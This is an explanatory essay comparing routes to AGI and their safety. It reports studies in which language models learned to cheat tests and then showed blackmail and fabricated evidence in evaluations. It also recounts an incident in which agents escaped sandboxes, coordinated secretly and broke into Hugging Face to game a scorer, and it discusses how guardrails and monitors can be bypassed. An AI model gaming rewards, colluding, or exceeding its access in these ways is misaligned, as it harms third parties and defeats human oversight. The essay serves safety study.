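In his reply, Byrnes divides an LLM's behaviour into three types: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and behaviour that is neither, such as rambling or grumpiness. Human text contains much more of the first type than the second. When people rate an LLM's answers, they can remove most of the third type but can't distinguish between the first two, so the ratio between those two stays the same. Training on checkable tasks then selects whatever succeeds, which he expects to favour the second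 type. He says this training makes the LLM more competent but worsens the ratio, and he doesn't know whether developers could avoid this entirely.

The proportions in this account are illustrative. Byrnes based them on his general argument and on users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, rather than on measurements. The account suggests that his two futures differ more than he acknowledges. Developers who add reward training to an LLM start with something worth preserving and can test whether it gets worse during training. Developers of a brain-like AGI would have no such starting point, so they would have to create concern for people through the reward function, which he says nobody knows how to do.

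### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Several experiments have tested what happens when an LLM learns to cheat for reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The instructions included hints about how to pass the tests without solving the problem. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

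Jose and Stastny then tested these models in situations that had nothing to do with programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could fabricate evidence against a colleague to gain more influence. They also used another AI to hold conversations designed to provoke deception or other misconduct. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than those trained on a version of the problems where cheating was impossible.

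They also trained some models with an extra instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models cheated too and received the same rewards for it, but their scores for other misconduct stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

Reward alone therefore can't explain the misconduct. Jose and Stastny think the models had learned from human text to associate cheating with general wickedness, so training them to cheat made them act more like bad people. Giving them permission to cheat weakened that association, much as a student who uses notes in an open-book exam needn't see herself as dishonest. This is partly good news for the optimist, because human ideas still shaped what the models learned from reward. But it also means imitation can make the effects of reward training worse. An AI that had never learned from human text wouldn't have this association,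 though it might still cheat whenever cheating was rewarded.

The link was hard to remove in advance. Jose and Stastny trained other models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. These models' answers described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, the models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents or the extra instruction. A model's stated beliefs may be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

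The study covers one model and one set of tasks, with four or five training runs for each condition. Other studies have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment with open models and found low rates of misconduct, with wide margins of error. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned in other ways. Learning to cheat can lead an LLM to misbehave in other ways, but nobody yet knows how often.

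Imitation can also pass on cheating. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that the new model can pick up cheating when just 1% of those answers contain it. These models cheated again during later reward training, which strengthened the habit and spread it to other tasks. Byrnes trusts imitation because LLMs copy people who are mostly not ruthless, but this reason gets weaker as more of their training data comes from other AI systems.

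### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. The company had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had not meant them to communicate or use the internet.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had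 already released. The agents gained control of several servers and obtained some private data.

Many had impossible tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Early reports, including one from Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, because they hoped to trick it into accepting a cheat. They had AI analysts classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

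| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details that might be useful | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row resembles the general drive for resources that Omohundro predicted. However, the classifications may contain errors, because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the records and had no time to check its results carefully.

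The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. They had already worked out the answers that OpenAI's scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had found them. So they were acting on a mistaken belief about what would earn a good score.

The agents' reasoning shows that they often knew the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative.

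Some agents ended their own tasks early, or risked failing them, to gather information for the others, which a simple pursuit of reward would not explain. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents worked together on shared tasks. If that training rewarded helping, the sacrifices could still result from reward. They could also come from human stories about loyalty to a group, and the records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

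### Poor containment or bad training

LeCun sees no evidence in these incidents that the AI itself was dangerous. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). He blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" and called the incidents "totally preventable".

OpenAI's own account supports much of this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how serious the earlier behavior was. OpenAI also hadn't run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports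 that the company failed to act on several warnings.

Better sandboxes would have kept the agents in, but that doesn't explain why they tried to get out. OpenAI had told them to use one particular flaw in one particular program, so getting out was not what it had asked for in any ordinary sense. LeCun's description fits only if "asked" means "rewarded", which is close to what Byrnes fears.

Some evidence points to reward training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the run. Training had reinforced this cheating, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the tests. Attempts to share data with other agents also increased during training.

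This part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The questions that the outside investigators had agreed on with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs cause such misbehaviour.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. LeCun could cite this as support for better system design. But it also suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their situation, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed and ruthless goal. It is easier to explain if the system learned from human text how to behave in different roles, though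 a ruthless system that expected to get caught might also behave well.

The incident can't show which kind of training is more dangerous, because the agents had learned from both. They also had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, several days to work. A fair comparison would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to two equally capable systems, one trained on human text and one not. Nobody has built the second, though Ineffable hopes to make a general system that learns without human examples. For now, most evidence about that kind of learning comes from narrow agents like the one that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners.

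## Designs proposed as safer routes

Some researchers want to replace today's LLM agents with designs they expect to be safer. Yann LeCun would give an agent fixed rules about which outcomes it may cause, while Yoshua Bengio would build a system with no goals. Eric Drexler would divide the work among many limited systems. Supporters of whole brain emulation would copy a mind that already cares about people. If any of them is right, people have a reason to choose the route to AGI deliberately.

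### LeCun's planning agents

LeCun thinks today's agents act badly because almost none of them can predict the effects of their actions. He said that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

LeCun has also argued that LLMs can't become controllable without a major redesign. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he said that every token an LLM writes has some chance *e* of making the answer wrong, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and by 2026 some could complete tasks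 that take a skilled person many hours, so this part of his case now looks weak.

His own proposal doesn't depend on it. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described an agent that chooses an action as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
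4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the system repeats steps 2 to 5 until it settles on a good plan.
6. The system carries out the first action, looks at the world again and starts over.

The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

*IC* is the intrinsic cost, which developers write and the system can't change by learning. *TC* is a learned estimate of future intrinsic cost. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun divided the agent's objectives into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which never change and apply to every predicted state along the way. He described this as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to The Decoder, his examples of guardrails include obedience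 to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen where a child is playing. With invented costs, it might compare these plans:

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Go around the table | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait for the child to leave | 12 | 0 | 12 |

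The robot goes around the table. It did not need training on kitchens with children in them, because the rule is about outcomes, which the world model predicts.

### What belongs in the cost module

Steven Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how AGI will work. He agrees that the design could lead to a controllable system, but only if someone first works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that this problem is hard and that nobody knows how to solve it.

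In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests giving an AI drives such as pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. Byrnes points out that an AI with these drives would have reasons to escape human control. For instance, if people might not recharge it, it would do better to secure its own power supply. Removing the three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives it a reason to gather resources.

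LeCun also suggests giving the AI social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding. Byrnes imagines engineers building these drives by paying people to rate video frames for human joy, praise and pain, training a network to predict the ratings, and then freezing that network inside the cost module. An AI with this cost module could get nearly perfect scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it deliriously.

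The planner makes such mistakes more likely because it searches for low-cost plans, including those whose cost the cost module underestimates. In the kitchen example, suppose the network that detects people fails in the dark. A plan to switch off the light and walk straight past the child might then have a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0, and the robot would choose it. If the network misses only one dangerous plan in 1,000, a planner that examines 100,000 dangerous plans will find about 100 that appear safe. A better planner would examine more dangerous plans and so find more that appear safe.

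Making the guardrails permanent would also make any error the developers put in them permanent. LeCun's 2022 design also leaves two ways around the guardrails. A separate module sets the weight of each term in the intrinsic cost, so it could reduce a term's influence to zero while the term itself stayed fixed. The agent can also turn a practised skill into a quick reaction that uses neither the world model nor the cost module. This saves computing time, but nothing then checks the action against the guardrails before the agent takes it.

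One response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for his layered world model.) LeCun's 2022 design already has one advantage over the version Byrnes imagines. Its cost module uses the system's internal description of a scene instead of raw video, so it might still recognize a child in the dark. But the world model keeps learning, and the meaning of its internal description could shift while the cost module stayed the same. Engineers could slow that learning, which would make the agent safer but less adaptable.

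LeCun treats safety as ordinary engineering and has often compared it to making jet engines reliable. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he predicts that AI systems will work like research assistants who may be smarter than their boss but still take instructions: "We will still tell them what to work on." This prediction describes what he wants from the design but doesn't show that the design would produce it.

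His claim is strongest for narrow tasks. Oil refineries have used the same planning method, which engineers call model predictive control, since around 1980. Their operators can list the quantities that matter, such as temperature and pressure, and set limits on each. AMI Labs, which promises plans "subject to safety guardrails", names industrial process control among its first applications. Byrnes's objection is about an AGI that could invent technologies, and would therefore have options that the people setting its limits had not anticipated.

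The design may even remove a source of safety that LLMs have. Byrnes attributes most of the decent behaviour of today's LLMs to their imitation of people, whereas this design's planner chooses actions by their predicted results, which he calls consequentialism. LeCun would let an agent infer experts' goals by watching them, so human examples could still shape part of the cost function. But he expects the fixed part to prevent bad behaviour, and nobody knows how to write that part.

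There is time to work on it. AMI Labs is in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. LeCun told his audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio would rather leave goals out than try to get them right. He and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities:

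P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The sum covers all the theories, each weighted by its probability given the data. Suppose the question is whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. One theory, with a weight of 90%, puts the risk at 0.1%, and another, with a weight of 10%, puts it at 30%. The combined risk is about 3.1%. A system that used only the most probable theory would answer 0.1%, and its users might never learn that a plausible rival theory put the risk at 30%.

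An LLM learns to write what a person might write next, whereas a Scientist AI would treat people's statements as evidence that could be mistaken or dishonest. A Scientist AI would have no goals to pursue in the world, so Omohundro's argument about drives, which assumes a system with goals, would not apply to it.

Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. To check an agent, it would estimate the chance that the agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. The limit would have to be very low. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 63%. Keeping that chance to about 1% requires a limit of 0.001% per action, and testers would need an enormous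 number of cases to confirm that such small estimates were accurate.

Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. Suppose someone asks it how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it answers 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank survives, but if it answers 95%, they panic and the bank fails. Both forecasts look accurate afterwards, so a system that learned from the results could come to favor forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world, or asking it only counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer.

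These precautions wouldn't stop people from turning a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal, even though the Scientist AI itself had none.

If Byrnes is right that discovery requires choosing what to investigate and changing plans when something fails, a system that only answers questions may not make much progress. A defender can reply that the system could estimate how much each experiment would reveal and let people choose among them. That would preserve human control, but science would then move only as fast as the people running it.

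In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with about $30 million in donations to develop Scientist AI. He told the *Guardian* that it would start from open-source models, demonstrate the method, and then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version on the scale of the leading LLMs. He also said that a system that checks an agent must be at least as smart as the agent. LawZero has not publicly demonstrated a system at that level, so the case for Scientist AI still rests mostly on theory.

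### Drexler's AI services

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could develop AI with superhuman abilities without building a superintelligent agent. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources, deliver its result and stop. To develop a medicine, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic, and a third design a clinical trial, with people deciding what to do at each stage.

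Some of the services would develop new services. AI could then speed up its own improvement without any one system rewriting itself. Developers would test each new service before releasing it, as software companies already do with their products.

Drexler expects this arrangement to be safer partly because developers can train services without rewarding them for persuading customers. They can judge a toxicity predictor, for example, solely by whether its predictions match laboratory results, regardless of whether customers like the answers. Customers can also ask several independently developed services the same question and compare the answers. It would be hard for services that can't communicate to coordinate a deception.

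LeCun favours a very different design, but he offers some support for the idea that specialised AI systems can do important work. In *Learning Abstractions* he notes that the AI models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he hopes for more general ones later.

Elsewhere the field has moved away from specialised systems since 2019. One LLM can now translate, write programs and summarise legal documents, because what it learns from one kind of text helps with others. Drexler anticipated some of this, and argued that a system can draw on broad knowledge while doing a narrow task. His distinction still makes sense, but it means the limits must come from how people use the model, not from what it can do, and a customer who wants the model to run a whole business will be tempted to remove them.

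The Hugging Face incident is a warning about those limits. OpenAI had given each agent a bounded task in its own sandbox, but hundreds of them still joined the attack. This shows that a collection of bounded tasks stays bounded only if somebody maintains the barriers, including against systems that look for gaps. The incident isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal, though, since nearly all the agents were copies of two models and their sandboxes didn't fully isolate them.

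### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's values along with the rest of the brain, so no one would have to write those values into code. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes how engineers might scan a brain. They would preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would then trace the cells and their connections. If the copy were accurate, an emulation of a kind and sensible person would also be kind and sensible.

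An emulation might run a thousand times faster than a human brain, copy itself or edit its own memories, and nobody knows how those powers would affect the emulated person's character. Its owners could also edit it, perhaps to make it more obedient. Even so, people have thousands of years of experience with human motives and none with those of an artificial mind.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that neuroscientists might learn enough to copy some of the brain's methods before they could copy a whole person. Developers could then build a powerful brain-inspired AI that lacks human values and that they don't understand well. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would be such a system if its developers worked out how the cortex learns but not how social instincts make people care about each other.

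Bostrom also points out that emulations wouldn't remove the need to make other AI safe. Someone, possibly the emulations themselves, would probably build artificial superintelligence later. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one, although the emulations might make the second safer by thinking about it faster and more carefully.

Some invented figures show how these considerations combine. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Emulations carry a 5% risk, but reduce the risk from the AI that follows them to 10%. The total risk with emulations first is:

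1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

That is lower than 20%, but suppose the research has a chance *q* of producing brain-inspired AI instead, with a 30% risk. The total risk is then 30% × *q* + 14.5% × (1 − *q*), which is higher than 20% when *q* is above about 35%. Someone who accepts these figures should support emulation research only if it has at least a roughly two-in-three chance of producing emulations first.

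A supporter could improve those odds by paying for brain scanning rather than theories of how the cortex learns, but the odds look poor at present. In 2024, a large team of researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also not enough to produce a working copy. Biologists have had one for a roundworm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't reproduce all the worm's behaviour on a computer.

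### How the designs compare

The table includes today's LLM agents for comparison.

| Design | Where its goals come from | Whether people can inspect its reasoning | Whether it learns after release | State of the work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents | Human text, feedback and rewards | Partly, through the chain of thought | Mostly through notes and new versions | In wide use |
| LeCun's planning agents | A task plus fixed costs written by developers | Plans and costs are separate parts, but the world model describes states in a code that people can't read directly | Yes, except for the fixed costs | Early research and building |
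| Scientist AI | It has none, but users choose the questions | It should give theories and probabilities that people can examine | It could take in new data under a fixed training objective | Mostly theory, with no public demonstration at the level of leading LLMs |
| AI services | Developers set a limited task for each service | People can check what passes between services, but each may be opaque | Developers would usually improve and test it separately | Specialised services are common, but general models have replaced many |
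| Whole brain emulation | The person whose brain engineers copied | They could record every simulated cell without understanding the thoughts | Yes, much as a person does | Wiring diagrams of very small brains |

None of these designs is clearly safer in every respect. An emulation would have the most familiar goals, but people might understand its reasoning least. A Scientist AI would avoid dangerous goals of its own, but could still help people who had them. LeCun's agents would keep learning after release, which would make them more useful but could undermine the safety tests developers ran beforehand.

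### Whether people can choose a route

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to influence which technologies arrive first by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, a government that feared engineered viruses might pay for better vaccines and air filters while restricting the riskiest experiments.

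This fits Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. Even if people eventually develop every important capability, they may still be able to choose the order. For AI, that could mean funding Scientist AI or research on LeCun's cost module now, and discouraging work on powerful agents until researchers know how to control them.

The policy only works if people can tell which technologies are dangerous and advance the safe ones without advancing the others. AMI Labs plans to share its research through open publications and open source. If its world models work, other developers could use them in agents with weak guardrails or none. In LeCun's design, the guardrails are a separate part of the cost function, so anyone with the code could delete them.

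A safer design also has to compete with agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI" that would work like Google Maps, which recommends a route but leaves the driving to you. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argued that agents would outcompete tool AIs.

As AI gets faster, waiting for human approval slows it down more in relative terms, so companies that stop asking for approval gain a larger economic advantage. Suppose an AI takes two seconds to decide on each step of a 100-step task, and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step. The task takes a little over three minutes without a supervisor and 53 minutes with one. If the next version thinks ten times as fast, the task takes 20 seconds without a supervisor and still about 50 minutes with one.

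Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which problems deserve more thought, whereas a tool needs someone to make these choices for it. Even a company that only wanted accurate answers might therefore build an agent to find them. Scientist AI faces the same difficulty if discovery depends on choosing what to investigate.

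Developers have mostly behaved as Gwern expected. LeCun complained at Brown that everybody in AI now talks about systems that act. But agents don't outcompete tools everywhere. Biologists use AI to predict protein structures without asking it to run their laboratories, and many drivers who rely on a route planner are happy to steer. Tools can compete when the answer itself is what people value, when mistakes are serious, or when people enjoy making the decision. But the most profitable uses of AGI, such as running whole departments, don't fit any of these conditions well.

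A safer design that can't compete on its merits might still be widely adopted if it arrives first. In the 1950s the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and this early lead helped make them the standard for power stations around the world. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that they might not have been the best design. Engineers, suppliers and regulators had learned to work with them, which made it harder for rivals to catch up. An early lead for a safe kind of AI could have the same effect. But someone could still build the dangerous kind, so the safe system would have to help others prevent or withstand it.

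Governments can also protect a safer product from cheaper competition. White phosphorus destroyed the jawbones of some workers who made matches with it. Safety matches were on sale by the 1850s, but many manufacturers kept using white phosphorus because it made cheap matches that would strike on almost any surface. These matches largely disappeared only after several European countries agreed to ban them in 1906 and the United States taxed them heavily from 1913.

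A chemist could test a match for white phosphorus in a few minutes, but no test that simple can show whether an AI system has goals. A few lines of code can also connect a system that only answers questions to one that acts on the answers. A rule that protected Scientist AI from competition would therefore have to cover the whole product and how people use it.

Scientist AI could avoid part of this problem if it were used as a checker, because a company could keep its profitable agent and have Scientist AI review the agent's actions. The checker would have to be cheap, fast and accurate enough to be worth using, but it wouldn't have to be better than an agent at running a company. LeCun's design is less exposed to the problem because it is already an agent and could compete for the same customers. Its commercial success would be good for safety only if someone had first worked out what to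 put in the cost module.

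## Which safety research would carry over to a different kind of AI

Researchers run most AI safety experiments on LLMs because LLMs are the most capable systems available. If AGI is a different kind of system, some of the results will still apply and others will be useless. If the planning claim holds for research, this loss would be too small to worry about.

### Two starting points

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 for planning around the AI that people already know how to build. He used the term "prosaic AI alignment" for the problem of aligning an AGI built without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, perhaps a much larger version of the neural networks of the day. Christiano didn't claim that AGI would definitely be built this way, but researchers could start on this version of the problem at once, since they can't test safety measures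 on algorithms that don't exist.

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about alignment, claimed in 2023 that current AIs provide nearly no data on how to align AGI. He starts from people, the only generally intelligent beings anyone has studied. People can make secret plans and carry them out against opposition, and some groups have tried to exterminate others over small differences in values. Ruthenis expects any AGI to be capable of the same. Optimists often say LLMs show no sign of secret planning. He agrees, but concludes from this that LLMs aren't AGI, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how AGI would behave. People also call the computer-controlled enemies in old video games AI, but nobody would study them to learn how LLMs think.

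He worries most about a researcher who correctly decides that LLMs are safe, then makes a small change to the architecture to remove some limit on what they can do. If that limit was also what made them safe, the new system could be dangerous while the researcher still thinks of it as an LLM with a minor improvement.

Several critics thought "nearly no data" was too strong. One imagined people who feared an alien invasion. If scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet, about as clever as a chimpanzee, and taught it to summarise novels and follow instructions, the critic thought this would be real evidence about alien minds. Ruthenis answered that a tribe that raises a friendly puppy from a nearby city learns nothing about whether the city's rulers want the tribe's land. The critic replied that the tribe already knows how human rulers think, whereas we are so unsure how AGI will work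 that even loosely related evidence helps.

Bayes' rule can show how much it helps. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will be hard to align. She would have expected well-behaved LLMs with a probability of 90% if AGI is easy to align and 60% if it is hard. After seeing well-behaved LLMs, she should lower the chance that AGI is hard to align to 40%:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

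Ruthenis in effect thinks the 90% and the 60% should be almost equal. Another critic partly agreed, noting that the theories predicting disaster from AGI also predict roughly how today's systems behave.

Ruthenis later conceded that his wording might have been too strong, and he accepts that researchers can learn something from current systems about how training shapes behaviour. He also expected LLMs of any size to pose no risk of human extinction, as long as developers kept the training methods of the time. Developers have since added far more reward-based training. In the Hugging Face attack, LLM agents pursued unauthorised aims together, so researchers now have at least some data of the kind he thought was missing.

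### Google DeepMind's assumption

Safety plans rarely state which route to AGI they assume, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future.

They define this paradigm broadly, as using increasing amounts of computing power and data through learning and search, with increasingly efficient algorithms. Their examples of alternatives are emulated human minds and systems that hardly learn. By this definition, the system Silver wants to build at Ineffable would belong to the current paradigm, and LeCun's planning agents probably would too. But the plan concentrates on foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, so many of its methods would fit LLMs better than Silver's system or LeCun's agents.

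Shah and colleagues consider two ways they could be wrong. The first is that progress within the paradigm might stop. They think this is unlikely before 2030 because the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. They also cite a study that found a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by then. The computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has also halved about every eight months.

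The second objection is that a new paradigm might replace this one. They reply that the current paradigm has a large lead in money and trained people, that investors have little reason to fund rivals while it keeps improving, and that no mature rival exists. They admit that the rising cost of training could make a cheaper method more attractive. Investors have since put billions of dollars into companies with other ideas, which weakens the claim about funding, but none of those companies has shown a system that can compete with the leading LLMs.

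The two errors would have very different consequences. If progress stopped, dangerous AI would not arrive, so much of the research and most of the protection would be unnecessary. Shah and colleagues say that if a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

They might not have long to do that. The plan also assumes that gradual growth in computing power and research effort won't produce sudden jumps in capabilities, so researchers could test each safety measure on slightly weaker systems first. If Byrnes is right that a new paradigm could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, both assumptions would fail together.

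Part of DeepMind's safety plan would carry over to a different kind of AI. DeepMind wants to treat an AI as a possibly disloyal employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. This doesn't require understanding how the AI works internally, just as a bank can limit and monitor its staff without knowing how their brains work. The plan's protection against misuse is less likely to carry over, because it assumes that dangerous capabilities will come from a few large developers who can put safeguards on their models. If people could assemble a dangerous system from parts that are each easy to copy, a criminal could rebuild any protected part without its safeguards.

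### Tests of behaviour

Research that studies an AI only through its inputs and outputs is the easiest to reuse. For example, a tester can ask any system to break into a practice computer network and see whether it succeeds. The practice network, the scoring program and the software that runs thousands of trials would work with a new design, though perhaps only with a new interface.

Tests of character are harder to reuse. Suppose a tester shows an LLM a bad poem, says "I wrote this", and finds that the model praises it. The same model may well flatter people about their business plans, because it learned from human text that some people flatter in both situations. An AI that had learned only from reward might praise the poem because praise had earned points in similar tests, yet be frank about business plans. The test could be run on both systems, but it would help predict behaviour in other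 situations only for the LLM.

A system that recognises tests could behave well only during them. This is already a problem with LLMs, and a new design could be better at recognising tests. Test results would also go out of date if the system kept learning after its release.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network. Much of it assumes that only a few of a network's many learned features are active at any moment. Researchers record the network's internal state as a list of numbers, *x*, and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild *x* from a few components:

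*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern. Training makes this total as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The second term penalizes the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then check which inputs activate each pattern. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern in its Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in other languages and in pictures.

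The method should work on many other designs because a general AI could plausibly keep most of its knowledge inactive at any moment. It would know about both bridges and medieval law, for example, but would rarely need both at once. Lessons about the method would transfer too. For instance, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every pattern. If a pattern's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the total is (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*, which is smallest when *f* is 0.9. Researchers corrected this with a version that sets weak patterns to zero and leaves strong ones alone. The penalty can cause this error whether or not a network processes language, so the correction would help with any network where the error occurs.

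The findings themselves would not transfer so easily. Researchers would have to train a new autoencoder for the new system and work out what each pattern meant. If the system kept learning, a pattern's meaning could change after they had labelled it. Researchers can also change an LLM's behaviour by strengthening a pattern, but there is less reason to expect this to work in a different design.

The next kind of AI may share parts with today's, though. Developers already combine transformers with other networks, such as state-space models, which compress earlier input into a running summary. Research on transformers would still apply to the transformer parts of such a mixture, but understanding each part wouldn't be enough to predict how the whole system behaves.

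### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Researchers could label a new system's patterns much faster if it had learned the same concepts as an LLM. They might even train an LLM to translate the system's internal states into English. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which gives a reason to hope that different systems do learn similar concepts. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, the hypothesis is that networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if they differ in architecture, task and type of data. The proposed reason is that they are all learning about the same world.

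One way to test this is to give two networks the same items and compare which items each treats as similar. For each item, the researcher finds the *k* most similar items in each network and calculates:

agreement = (number of neighbours the networks share) / *k*

If *k* is ten and the networks share four neighbours for a photo of a beagle, the agreement for that photo is 0.4. The researcher averages this score over all the items. One network can be a language model that processes captions while the other processes the photos. In the 2024 experiments, agreement between vision and language networks rose with capability but reached only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues weren't sure how strong a similarity this indicated.

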